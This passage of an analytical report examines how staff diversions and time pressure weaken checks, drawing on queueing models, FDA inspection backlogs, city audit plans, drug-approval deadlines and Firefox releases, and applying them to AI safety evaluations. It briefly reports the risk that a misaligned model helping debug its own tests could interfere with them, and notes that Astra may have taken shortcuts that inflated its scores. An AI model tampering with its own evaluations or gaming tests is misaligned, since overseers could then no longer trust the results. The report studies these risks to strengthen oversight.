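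The share of capacity in use is ρ = λ/μ. As long as ρ is below 1, the average request waits ρ/(1 − ρ) service times before the team starts on it, where a service time is the average time the team takes to complete a request. At ρ = 0.85, the wait is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 service times. If the team loses 10 per cent of its capacity, ρ rises to 0.85/0.9 = 0.944 and the wait rises to 17 service times. Each service time is also 11 per cent longer, so the wait equals 18.9 of the original service times, more than three times as long as before.

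A team with more spare capacity suffers far less from the same loss. The waits below are all in original service times.

| Share of capacity in use | Mean wait | Share in use after losing 10% of capacity | Mean wait after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.556 | 1.4 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.778 | 3.9 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 0.944 | 18.9 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 1.000 | grows without limit |

In the model, the team eventually finishes every request, but any check that is unfinished at the release date is missed. The share of requests that the team finishes within t days of their arrival is 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t). Suppose a request takes two working days on average, and the release is 20 working days away. At ρ = 0.85, the team finishes about 78 per cent of new requests in time. With 10 per cent less capacity, it finishes about 39 per cent.

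These figures are long-run averages, and a queue this full would take years to reach the new average, far longer than a two-week diversion lasts. In those two weeks the team loses one day's work (10 per cent of ten days), and with 15 per cent of its capacity spare, it can catch up in about seven working days. The model is therefore more useful for lasting losses, such as departing staff who are never replaced or diversions that keep recurring. A real team also has several people working in parallel and can schedule much of its work in advance, which both tend to shorten waits. The exact numbers matter less than how steeply the wait rises as spare capacity runs out. The team in the example has no spare capacity, because its 20 evaluations use all 1,200 hours, so every unplanned request takes time from a planned evaluation even when nobody leaves.

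### How one emergency leads to the next

Repenning uses "fire fighting" to mean the unplanned use of staff to fix problems found late in a product's development. He built a model to explain why companies keep doing it although everyone agrees it is harmful. In the model, a company launches one product a year and each takes two years to develop, so its engineers always have one product close to launch and another at an early stage. Early work, such as finding out what customers want, prevents mistakes later. When time is short, the engineers work first on the product closest to launch and spend whatever hours are left on early work for the next one.

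Let f(s) be the share of early work that the engineers complete in year s. The chance that they get a design task wrong that year is

p(s) = a + b(1 − f(s − 1))

where a is the part of the error rate that early work cannot prevent and b is the part it can. The engineers have to redo every failed task, so D design tasks need D/(1 − p(s)) attempts in total. If the company has the capacity for K tasks a year and there are C early tasks, the share of early work they complete is

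f(s) = (K − D/(1 − p(s))) / C

with 0 and 1 as the lower and upper limits.

This year's f, the share of early work completed, therefore determines next year's. In the case Repenning plots, engineers who complete 60 per cent of the early work one year complete about 70 per cent the next and almost 95 per cent the year after, because fewer mistakes leave them more time. If they complete only 40 per cent, they manage about 25 per cent the next year, and the share keeps falling until they do no early work at all. The tipping point is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. The company recovered when Repenning raised the workload by 20 per cent for a single year, but it never recovered from a one-year rise of 25 per cent.

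A tipping point exists only if the company's engineers have enough time when they do everything properly, but not when they skip all the early work. With more capacity than that, the company always recovers, and with less it always declines. Between these cases, the more of its capacity the company uses, the smaller the shock needed to push it into decline. Repenning points out that a company that wants to be certain of recovery needs so much spare capacity that it cancels out the efficiency gained from working properly.

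He also explains why managers don't learn from this. Moving people to a troubled product visibly helps right away, but the harm appears a year later in a different product. Managers then tend to blame the engineers and ask for more reports, which take up even more of the engineers' time.

Repenning and colleagues drew on more than five years of research at American manufacturers, including four case studies and over 15 months at one site. But the tipping point comes from simulation, and where it falls depends on the numbers they put in.

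For safety evaluators, the closest equivalent of early work is building tests for the next model. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cyber evaluations and that the company was prioritizing harder ones. It did not blame a lack of staff. But a team that loses people between launches may start the next round with tests that no longer show differences between models. It would then have to write new tests in the weeks meant for running them, as in Repenning's cycle.

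His model fits the running of tests less well. A badly designed product fails as a prototype, and the engineers go back to it. Skipping a safety evaluation causes no such failure, so the team learns of a problem the evaluation would have caught only if it shows up in another test or after release. Missing evaluations can therefore accumulate for several models without causing an emergency.

### What a well-run team can save

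A team that can't finish every evaluation can rank them and drop the least valuable first. Suppose the four biology evaluations have weights of 5, 4, 2 and 1 instead of 3 each, so that their total is still 12. If the specialists run the first two, the team keeps 9 of the 12 points in biology, and its risk-weighted coverage is 25 out of 28, or 89 per cent, instead of 79 per cent. Ranking the evaluations therefore halves the weighted loss without any extra hours, although the missing evaluations are all still in biology.

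Companies can also decide in advance when to test less. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that Anthropic's policy required new evaluations under its safety framework in two cases. The first was when a model was "notably more capable" on automated tests in risky areas, by an amount equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods). The second was when six months of finetuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic ran automated tests voluntarily. In July 2026, Anthropic relied on a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5. It had already judged the alignment risk from the more capable Claude Fable 5 to be very low, and it found no new worrying properties in Opus 5.

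Rules like these are more trustworthy than a manager's choices during an emergency, because the company writes them before it knows who will be available. A manager in a hurry is likely to keep the automated tests, which need few people, and cut the slow ones that depend on experts. But human judgment can matter more than automated results. Opus 4.6's benchmark results were too high to easily rule out the next danger threshold for automated AI research, so Anthropic relied mainly on people's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees.

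Slack helps if the people who have it can do the missing work. A plan that used only 85 per cent of the team's 1,200 hours would leave 180 spare, more than the 120 that the diversion takes. But only 36 of those spare hours would belong to the two specialists, so biology would still be 84 hours short.

To make up all the lost hours through overtime, each specialist would have to spend 60 hours a week on evaluations instead of 30 during the two weeks they are present. Few people could do that well, though Project X shows that a determined team can rescue a launch. Repenning lists fatigue, burnout, further mistakes and turnover among the harmful effects. If overtime saves 120 hours but drives one specialist to resign, the company loses 540 hours.

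Automation is a more promising way to save time, but new tools would have to halve the work in each of the four biology evaluations to fit them all into 120 hours. If the tools saved a third, the specialists could finish three. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with its own tests in this way, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence came from tests the model had helped to repair. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, says that most of the system card consists of Claude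 evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Automation may therefore help staff complete more evaluations while making each result less reliable.

In Repenning's model, the trouble arises because managers favour whatever is closest to launch. The same rule may be the best protection for release evaluations, which are also close to launch. If an AI model cannot be released without its biology results, the specialists are already doing urgent launch work, and moving them would delay the release. Evaluations for a later model don't have this protection, and neither do those that a company can leave unfinished and still release on time.

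## Audit and inspection plans left unfinished

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require the chief audit executive, who heads an organisation's internal audit team, to revise the audit plan when necessary and to tell the board how a lack of resources affects what the auditors will cover. The executive can show compliance with a written comparison of the plan and the available resources. The Institute also recommends that the executive and the board discuss resources every quarter, including whether to fill a gap with outside firms, guest auditors or better technology. When the board assesses the team, it should consider progress towards completing the plan.

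These rules do not require auditors to complete any minimum share of the plan. A chief audit executive who loses two specialists to an urgent project can drop their audits and still comply, as long as the board knows and agrees. The rules are meant to keep directors from believing that auditors have examined something they never reached.

### City audit plans

Some American cities publish enough about their audits for outsiders to notice a shortfall. In Anchorage, Alaska, the director of internal audit prepares a plan at the start of each fiscal year for the Assembly and mayor to approve, according to the Anchorage Office of Internal Audit's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). New York's city charter requires an annual summary of audit work, which the City Comptroller publishes as the *Report to the Mayor and City Council on City Comptroller Audit Operations* (2025).

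Dallas auditors completed 16 performance audits and four attestation engagements (checks on specific claims or figures) in fiscal year 2025. According to the Dallas Office of the City Auditor's *Fiscal Year Annual Report 2025* (2026), they completed or started nine of the 17 planned engagements that council members or city managers had requested, or 53 per cent. That percentage covers only the requested work, not the whole plan, and it includes engagements that had started but not finished.

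Sacramento's auditors similarly completed or started 54 per cent of their work plan in fiscal year 2026, and completed eight projects, according to the Sacramento Office of the City Auditor's *City Auditor Reports*. In the office's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*, the city auditor, Farishta Ahrary, wrote that the office was working to fill vacancies so that it could carry out its "ambitious work plan". The vacancies may partly explain the 54 per cent figure, but that report covers the previous year, and an ambitious plan can have a low completion rate even when every post is filled.

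An urgent assignment can also displace a planned audit even when no staff have left. In Denton, Texas, the city replaced a planned follow-up review of network management with one of animal services. Voice of Denton's *Denton City Auditor’s First Quarter Report Highlights Progress and Challenges* traces the change to a city council direction of 7 January 2025, six weeks before the city amended the plan. The number of audits in the plan stayed the same, but residents can see which review the city dropped, when, and at whose request.

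Auditors also take on assignments that are not in the audit plan. The Albuquerque Office of Internal Audit's *FY25 Annual Report* lists four performance audits and three follow-up audits, along with salary evaluations for the mayor and councillors, done for an independent commission. Such work takes up auditors' hours, but an office that expects it can leave time for it. The Avondale City Auditor in Arizona allowed for unexpected work by aiming to complete 80 per cent of its planned audits, and then finished them all. It may have had ample staff or a modest plan.

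### Device reviewers move to emergency work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a much larger diversion during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its device centre reviews medical devices, including diagnostic tests and ventilators, before companies sell them. In April 2021, Shuren, who directed the centre, and Maisel described the effect on it in *A Year Into the Pandemic*. In 2020 the centre received more than 17,000 ordinary files and more than 5,500 submissions for emergency use authorisation, which lets a company supply a product during an emergency without the usual approval. Together these raised the number of submissions by 38 per cent.

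The centre moved staff from product areas with less pandemic work to those with more. Over half of its staff and managers worked directly on the pandemic response, and many of the others took on extra non-pandemic work to free them. People worked nights and weekends. The centre used one-time money from Congress to hire temporary employees and sent some files to outside reviewers.

Ordinary files still piled up. Delays were worst in the office for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or saliva, because it had to handle a large number of new COVID-19 tests. The office paused some ordinary reviews and turned away most pre-submissions, in which a manufacturer asks for feedback before applying, unless they concerned COVID-19 or met another priority, such as a significant effect on public health. Divisions that handled ventilators and protective equipment still answered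 pre-submissions but expected to take 120 days instead of the usual 70.

Shuren and Maisel reported in *Looking Ahead to 2022 as FDA's CDRH Manages a Sustained Increase* that the paused reviews had resumed by June 2021, and that by December reviewers had finished all of them or were working on them. The office planned to accept more kinds of diagnostic pre-submission from January 2022, and Shuren and Maisel announced in *FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health's Continued Efforts* that it would accept all kinds from June. They wrote in *Emerging From the Pandemic*, about three and a half years after the pandemic began, that the centre had kept to normal timelines for new submissions for almost a year. The disruption had therefore lasted roughly two and a half years.

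In April 2021 the centre's delays were concentrated in the divisions that received the emergency requests and the extra staff. The product areas outside the emergency had lent staff but were mostly keeping to their usual timelines. This pattern suggests that moving reviewers does not fully explain the delays. Many diagnostics reviewers stopped their planned work without being reassigned, because the urgent files came to them.

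Growth in ordinary work explains little of the delay. If the total of about 22,500 submissions was 38 per cent higher than the year before, the earlier total was about 16,300. On that basis, ordinary submissions grew by about 4 per cent, and emergency submissions made up almost 90 per cent of the increase.

This comparison is stronger evidence than a general statement that staff were busy, because all the divisions belonged to the same agency and worked through the same pandemic. However, managers chose whom to move and presumably took people from divisions that could spare them, so a division that lost staff at random might have done worse. Overtime and temporary workers also offset part of the loss.

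A team can sometimes meet its deadlines with fewer people. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes Tarver, a later head of the device centre, as saying the centre's performance remained "positive" with "fewer hands to help". That is the centre's own assessment, and meeting a deadline does not show how carefully reviewers read the files.

### The inspections that the pandemic stopped

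FDA inspectors also fell behind, but for a different reason. In March 2020 the agency paused most inspections to follow federal guidelines on limiting the spread of COVID-19. It continued only those it considered "mission-critical", for example because a product treated a serious disease and had no substitute. Most of the postponed inspections were routine surveillance visits to facilities whose products were already on sale. The FDA (2021) published these figures in May of that year. Its fiscal year begins in October.

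| Fiscal year | Planned surveillance inspections | Completed | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 18,000 | 16,920 | 94% |
| 2020 | nearly 21,000 | nearly 13,000 | about 62% |
| 2021, to the end of March | 26,250 | 2,953 | 11% |

A 35-day government shutdown accounts for some of the shortfall in 2019. The 2021 plan was larger because it included most of the inspections left over from 2020, and 23,297 inspections remained halfway through the year. These numbers are larger than any from the device centre, but they are poor evidence about diverted staff, because the inspectors would have stayed at home even if nobody had needed them elsewhere. They are more useful for showing what happens to checks after an organisation postpones them.

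The FDA caught up quickly on its most urgent checks but had much further to go on routine work. In March 2021 it still had to make 115 follow-up inspections that year at firms with serious earlier violations, and it had made them all by the end of September. In its November update, the FDA (2021) reported 4,849 domestic "oversight activities" since the spring, or 219 per cent of its target. (The printed target of 2,213 is slightly wrong, since its two parts add up to 2,123.) But the agency had expected to complete only about 14 per cent of the 15,514 outstanding domestic inspections, so it more than doubled its target and still had most of the work left. The 4,849 activities equal 31 per cent of that backlog, or 25 per cent without the 982 checks on importers under a separate programme. State and local inspectors visited nearly 4,000 more food facilities on the agency's behalf.

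The FDA then combined the remaining overdue food inspections with those due in 2022 and ranked them all by priority in a new list. It reasonably dropped some firms that had closed. Mammography clinics need an inspection every year, but those that missed one in 2020 did not get two in 2021, so their postponed inspections were in effect cancelled.

A new product could not go on sale while the agency waited for the result of an inspection before approval, whereas factories due for routine surveillance kept selling while they waited for an inspector. In March 2021, 68 applications were late solely because of a pending inspection or facility assessment. At the end of September the number was 60, including new applications, and nearly 90 per cent of these needed an inspection or assessment abroad.

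### Why drug inspections stayed low

Inspectors did not return to their earlier pace once travel became possible again. The annual totals of drug factory inspections below come from *Drug Safety* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Fiscal year | Domestic | Foreign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 694 | 977 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 376 | 374 | 750 |
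| 2021 | 306 | 59 | 365 |
| 2022 | 487 | 276 | 763 |
| 2023 | 444 | 621 | 1,065 |

The FDA conducted 36 per cent fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019. FDA officials said that reduced investigator capacity had limited the number. Vacancies among drug investigators rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Between the start of fiscal year 2022 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 positions and lost 105. The new hires could not immediately replace the lost capacity, because new investigators start with domestic inspections only, and GAO estimates that full training can take two to three years.

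The yearly figures allow a partial test of the officials' explanation. The FDA had returned to normal domestic operations in July 2021, before fiscal year 2022 began. Foreign inspections in fiscal year 2022 were still less than a third of their 2019 level, so travel took up less of investigators' time. Yet investigators completed 30 per cent fewer domestic inspections than in 2019. A year later, foreign inspections more than doubled, while domestic ones fell by another 9 per cent. One would expect this pattern if too few people were doing both kinds of inspection, and it is hard to explain by travel restrictions alone.

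Empty posts can't account for the whole drop. Vacancies in the main pool rose from 20 to 37, leaving about 8 per cent fewer people in post. Inexperience probably matters too, as the FDA says, and some inspections now need more staff. In a pilot programme of unannounced foreign inspections, for safety, the agency sends two investigators instead of the usual one. Later waves of the virus may also have slowed work. The totals may overstate the drop in coverage because they leave out inspections by European regulators that the FDA accepted in place of its own. In an earlier review, GAO attributed the backlog of foreign inspections to both pandemic disruption and staff shortages, without estimating how much each contributed.

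Because the FDA had postponed inspections, more factories had gone five years without one or had never been inspected. Visiting them left less time for the factories that the agency's risk model ranked as most dangerous. For 2024 the FDA planned shorter visits to some low-risk sites so that it could fit in more inspections. As a result, the share of planned inspections at higher-risk factories rose for the first time since the pandemic began, but GAO found that the backlog was still influencing which factories the FDA chose to inspect.

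Investigators who left cited heavy workloads and frequent travel, among other reasons. The FDA had no complete plan to reduce either, because the likely remedies would also reduce the number of inspections. This resembles Repenning's cycle, in which managers protect this year's output in ways that reduce next year's. More money does not necessarily break the cycle; GAO's *FDA* (2026) reports that the agency's funding grew between 2008 and 2024, while trouble recruiting, keeping and training staff reduced its capacity to inspect.

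An agency can also miss a target because the target was unrealistic. The FDA has not met its legally required number of food inspections since 2018, and its officials say in GAO's *Food Safety* (2025) that they need more inspectors. But a 2011 law set a minimum of 600 foreign food inspections and doubled it every year for five years, to 19,200, which the FDA has called unachievable. An inspection of a high-risk foreign food facility cost $24,500 on average in 2018, so 19,200 of them would cost about $470 million a year. Officials who want a bigger budget also have a reason to blame a lack of staff. They may still be right, but a comparison would be stronger evidence than their word.

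Losing support staff can reduce the number of inspections. ProPublica reports that foreign food inspections began to decline early in the second Trump administration, after 65 per cent of the staff in the divisions that coordinated travel and budgets had left or lost their jobs. Inspections were on track to reach their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic years. The order of events supports a link, and the mechanism is plausible because inspectors cannot visit factories abroad unless someone arranges and pays for the trip. But this is a before-and-after comparison during a period of wider cuts, so other changes may have contributed.

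### How far the comparison carries over to AI companies

At AI companies, as at the FDA's device centre, urgent work may be assigned to the same people who were due to do the planned checks. An investigator who looks only for transfers between teams could miss an evaluator who stayed in the same team but spent the month on the launch. Losing support staff would probably have a similar effect at AI companies too. If the engineers who maintain the testing software leave, biology specialists may be unable to run their evaluations even though all the specialists are still there.

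AI companies rarely publish their evaluation plans. In contrast, Anchorage's elected officials approve a plan that the public can read about, and the FDA published how many inspections it had planned, completed and postponed. GAO could also obtain staffing data from the FDA and interview its investigators, while outsiders seldom have that kind of access to an AI company.

Legal duties put pressure on agencies to catch up on missed inspections. A food facility that is overdue for inspection stays overdue because the law sets the interval, and the agency has to explain itself to Congress. A company that chose its own evaluations can more easily decide that a missing one no longer matters. Some developers have commitments under their safety frameworks or the EU code, but they still have much more freedom over which evaluations to run than the agency has over how often to inspect.

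Auditors and inspectors also work in cycles. A factory that misses an inspection this year will probably still be there next year, and the figures for 2019 provide a baseline for 2023. A late evaluation of an AI model can still be useful while people use the model, but GPT-6 Astra had a successor within about two months. Tests also change from one model to the next, so it is hard to say how many evaluations a company would normally have completed.

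Safety evaluations that a company must finish before a release are like the FDA's inspections before approval. The rest are more like its routine surveillance inspections, because the public uses the product while the check is delayed. The FDA could hold back a manufacturer's product, whereas at an AI company the same executives may decide both where the evaluators work and whether to release the model without their evaluations.

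## Checks that are completed with less care

A team can finish every check on its evaluation plan and still find less than it should. This might happen to the two biology specialists if they ran all four of their evaluations at half depth. Outsiders would struggle to tell what the specialists had missed, because AI companies rarely publish how many hours they spend on a test. However, drug reviewers, financial auditors, food inspectors and software developers also have limited time to check things, and researchers have compared their results under more and less pressure.

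### Drugs approved just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge drug companies fees in exchange for accepting deadlines. Since 1997, the deadlines have been six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. The FDA completes a review of every drug it approves, so if the drugs it approves in a hurry prove more dangerous, the cause cannot be a skipped review.

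In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline with other drugs. They counted how many later had a severe safety problem, meaning withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning on the label. They first reported rates of 14 per cent for the near-deadline drugs and 3 per cent for the rest. After the FDA pointed out mistakes in their data, Carpenter admitted that they had omitted four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others.

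The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from almost five to three. The dispute mattered because the numbers are small. The corrected rates correspond to about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others. If four of the 13 were counted in error, the near-deadline rate would fall from 15 to 10 per cent.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. It found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Based on data from the FDA's advisory committees, the paper suggests that the deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when the agency settles a drug's label and its plans for managing the risks.

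A drug with worrying trial results might take longer to review and so reach the deadline. It would then be more dangerous than other drugs even if nobody had hurried the review. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that Carpenter's team had left out obvious confounding variables (factors that could affect both a drug's timing and its safety) and that the new data contained clear errors. When they corrected the data and added such variables, the relationship between timing and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 paper, so he, like Carpenter, had some interest in the answer.

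Later work has not settled the matter. Patient Care Online summarises an analysis of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 71 had a safety event after approval. Drugs approved near the deadline had significantly more of these events, but so did psychiatric drugs and those with accelerated approval, so again the drugs themselves may have been riskier. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that most of the easily quantified information in an FDA review had no association with serious problems later. They concluded that reviewers might be unable to avoid such problems with the data they have. If that is right, another month with the same data would not help much, although an experienced reviewer may notice things that are hard to quantify.

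### Unofficial deadlines

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals around dates that have no official importance. They collected 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators made 15 per cent of the American approvals and 21 per cent of the others in December, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. The researchers know of no country that judges its drug regulators on their output for the calendar year. They think reviewers simply like to finish pending work before a break.

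Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved at other times of the same year. The estimate is about 23 per cent in the United States and 18 per cent in the European Union, though the American estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Drugs approved at the end of a month showed a similar excess. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving. Drugs approved that week had more adverse effects in the United States but not in Europe, where Thanksgiving is not a holiday.

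Cohen and colleagues then tested other explanations. They checked whether regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year, and found that December's drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or in how they acted on the body. They also checked whether companies time risky applications to reach tired reviewers in December, which would mean applying in February, or in June for a priority drug. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than the rest. Finally, because drugs taken by more people attract more reports, they adjusted the American data for market size, and the difference remained.

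The excess was larger when December was busier. In years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had on average about 10 per cent more reported adverse effects. This finding is the study's closest parallel to a team that has lost staff, since the same people presumably had more to do. But the researchers could not see rejected applications, so they had to infer the workload from approvals alone.

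When reviewers approve a drug, they also approve a particular dose, a list of uses and a set of warnings. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer in a hurry may approve an unsafe dose or fail to highlight a dangerous interaction with another drug. An AI evaluator could make a comparable mistake by running the right test on a model with the wrong settings.

Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure because many cases go unreported. The researchers' lowest estimate, 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union, assumes that hurried review caused the whole excess and that the suspected drugs caused the reported deaths. They also point out that patients may benefit from quicker approvals, which their data cannot show. Still, the holiday pattern is harder to dismiss than the link with official deadlines, because drug companies could hardly have arranged for regulators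 to decide on their more dangerous products just before Thanksgiving.

### Auditors in the busy season

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate. Many companies end their financial year on 31 December, so their audits all fall due in the same few months. López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, studied whether this bunching, which they call workload compression, affects the quality of the audits. They measured it as the share of an auditor's fees that comes from clients with the same year-end month. An auditor who earns $7 million of its $10 million in fees from December clients would have a compression of 0.7 for those clients.

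López and Peters used 8,384 observations from 2006 to 2009, each covering one company in one year. Companies with a December year-end had larger abnormal accruals, which are gaps between reported profit and cash flow that normal business does not explain. Managers can use accruals to make profits look better, and a good auditor should question them. The December companies were also more likely to meet or beat certain earnings benchmarks. Both patterns were stronger when the auditor's work was more compressed.

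Neither measure counts the errors that auditors missed, so the study does not measure how many more a busy auditor misses. Companies whose financial year ends in December may also differ from others in ways that affect their accounts. The compression result partly addresses this problem, because it depends on the auditor's other clients as well as the company's own year-end. But large companies may choose auditors whose work is concentrated in particular months.

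Experiments avoid that problem because the researcher decides who gets the heavy workload. Perry (2015) used a questionnaire to test how workload affects auditors' judgement and found no consistently significant effect, though the averages tended in the expected direction. A questionnaire probably can't reproduce three months of long days, so this result does not contradict López and Peters, but it makes their explanation less certain.

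According to Manne (2021), Joshua Khavis of the University at Buffalo found that accounting firms that overwork their staff are less likely to produce high-quality audits, even when the staff are satisfied with their careers. If the same is true of safety evaluators, their enthusiasm for a launch would not show that their tests were thorough.

The busy season is also more predictable than an urgent launch. Audit firms know months ahead when the work will arrive, and some psychologists argue that people cope better with stress they can foresee. An evaluator who learns on a Monday that a release is coming on Friday has only days to prepare. If those psychologists are right, an unexpected launch could do more harm than a busy season of the same intensity, though López and Peters did not test this.

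### The last inspection of the day

Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied much shorter periods of pressure in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), a working paper on thousands of food safety inspections. Inspectors cited fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day. They also cited fewer when an inspection risked keeping them at work past their usual hours. The sample included 5,328 first inspections of the day and 3,618 second ones, according to the supplement to the later journal version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*.

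All these visits count as completed inspections, so a manager who looked only at the number of visits would see no difference between an inspector's first and last visits.

According to the published abstract, inspectors also cited more violations at the next business after visiting one with poor or worsening compliance. This pattern was consistent with negativity bias, a tendency to react more strongly to bad results than to good ones.

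Inspectors may find fewer violations later in the day because they visit the worst places first. This explanation is less convincing for the effect of the previous visit, because one kitchen's hygiene does not depend on another's, although businesses in the same neighbourhood may be similar. It is also unclear which inspections are accurate, since inspectors may overlook real violations late in the day or cite trivial ones when they are fresh.

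The size of the harm is much less certain than its direction. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports that better schedules could reveal hundreds of thousands of overlooked violations a year across the United States and prevent 19 million illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospital stays. Extrapolating from one sample to those totals requires assuming that inspectors elsewhere react to their schedules the same way, that businesses correct the extra violations, and that the corrections prevent illness at a known rate.

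The schedule effect matters for AI tests that people grade. A virologist grading answers late in the evening, with a release due the next morning, may give a doubtful answer less thought than the first answer of the day.

### Firefox's faster releases

A shorter release schedule seems to have done little harm to Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla used to release a major version once a year or less often, but from version 5.0 it released one every six weeks. Engineers expected more crashes because they had always relied on long stabilisation periods, when they fixed faults and added nothing new.

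*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Foutse Khomh and colleagues, compared Firefox versions from before and after Mozilla moved to faster releases. They looked at bugs found after release, daily crashes and how long the browser ran before it failed. They considered the comparison fair because Mozilla's staff and development process had largely stayed the same. According to a summary on the software research blog *It Will Never Work in Theory* (2012), users did not meet significantly more bugs and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after users started it.

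Squarefree's *Rapid releases and crashes*, written by someone who worked on Firefox, reports that version 4.0.1, from before the change, had 1.6 crashes a day per 100 active users. Version 5.0.1 had 1.4, and version 6.0 had 1.6. These figures are compatible with the shorter uptime that Khomh and colleagues found, since a browser can crash sooner without crashing more often if people use it in shorter sessions. Both comparisons follow one product over time, so an unrelated improvement in the code could have hidden some harm from the faster schedule.

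Mozilla still had time to test after shortening the interval between releases because it had also changed how it prepared them. Several versions were in preparation at once, and each moved through a series of test channels with their own volunteer users, so each version still got 12 weeks of pure stabilisation. Engineers could also remove a troublesome feature knowing that the next release was only six weeks away.

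Some changes skipped part of this process. In *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*, Castelluccio, An and Khomh (2017) examined "patch uplift", in which Mozilla moves an urgent fix or a valuable feature straight into a later channel. They warn that a patch rushed through stabilisation can introduce new faults. Uplift resembles an AI company bringing a release forward more closely than the six-week cycle does, because the patch itself gets less testing.

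Researchers also disagree about some of the benefits. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mantyla, 2013) notes conflicting findings on whether rapid-release teams fix bugs faster or more slowly. The Firefox evidence still qualifies the other studies. Smaller releases contain fewer changes, and a team that protects its testing time can probably work to a faster schedule without missing many more problems. However, a new AI model can differ from its predecessor in every domain at once, and its developer cannot remove one dangerous ability as easily as Mozilla removed a feature.

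### Why a hurried AI test tends to reassure

The human studies make it plausible that AI evaluators under pressure find less in the checks they complete, but they don't show how much less. A 20 per cent rise in reported side effects is no basis for estimating what a rushed virology test would miss, and the effect varies even within a single profession. Bowrin and King (2010), in *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, found that time pressure changed auditors' effectiveness at different rates in the two tasks they studied, and they advised against assuming a uniform effect across an audit. Applying an estimate from auditors to people who test language models would be even less safe.

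Even if evaluators never got tired, hurried AI tests would probably miss some of what a model can do, because too little elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. For example, a model that runs out of its computing budget halfway through a task gets a zero, the same score as a model that could never have done it.

Suppose a team plans to try ten set-ups, each a different combination of prompts and tools, and two of them would take the model over a danger threshold. With time for all ten, the team finds out. If it has time for only five and picks them at random, the chance that it misses both is

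(8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) = 2/9, or about 22 per cent

If only one set-up works, the chance of missing it is 50 per cent. Experienced evaluators would do better by starting with the most promising set-ups. But leaving set-ups out can only lower the best score the team sees or leave it unchanged, so any resulting error makes the model look less capable than it is.

Astra's score on the test of tacit laboratory knowledge was above or below the danger threshold depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. The higher score is an upper limit, since the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. Even so, a team that stopped at the lower score would have reported a result 17 points below the threshold without knowing whether the model's true score was above or below it. Finding out takes further work, such as running the questions on a version of the model that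 does not refuse.

Tests for rare misbehaviour have a similar weakness. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 500, and the runs are independent. The table shows how likely a team is to see the behaviour at least once. It also shows the highest rate the team could not rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, if it never saw the behaviour.

| Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour | Highest plausible rate if the team sees nothing |
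|---|---|---|
| 250 | 39% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0.3% |

A team that cuts its runs from 1,000 to 250 will more often report that it saw nothing. Readers can allow for this if the report gives the number of runs, because they can calculate the uncertainty from it. They cannot do the same for poor elicitation. A thousand runs with a bad prompt produce a score with a narrow margin of error, but that margin does not include how much better the model would have done with a good prompt.

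Some mistakes made in a hurry make a model look more dangerous than it is. A team that did not read Astra's transcripts would have missed the shortcuts that may have inflated its scores. Trying many set-ups on a short test can also inflate the result, because the best of ten noisy scores is partly luck. The team can check for this by running the best-scoring set-up again on new questions, but that also takes time.

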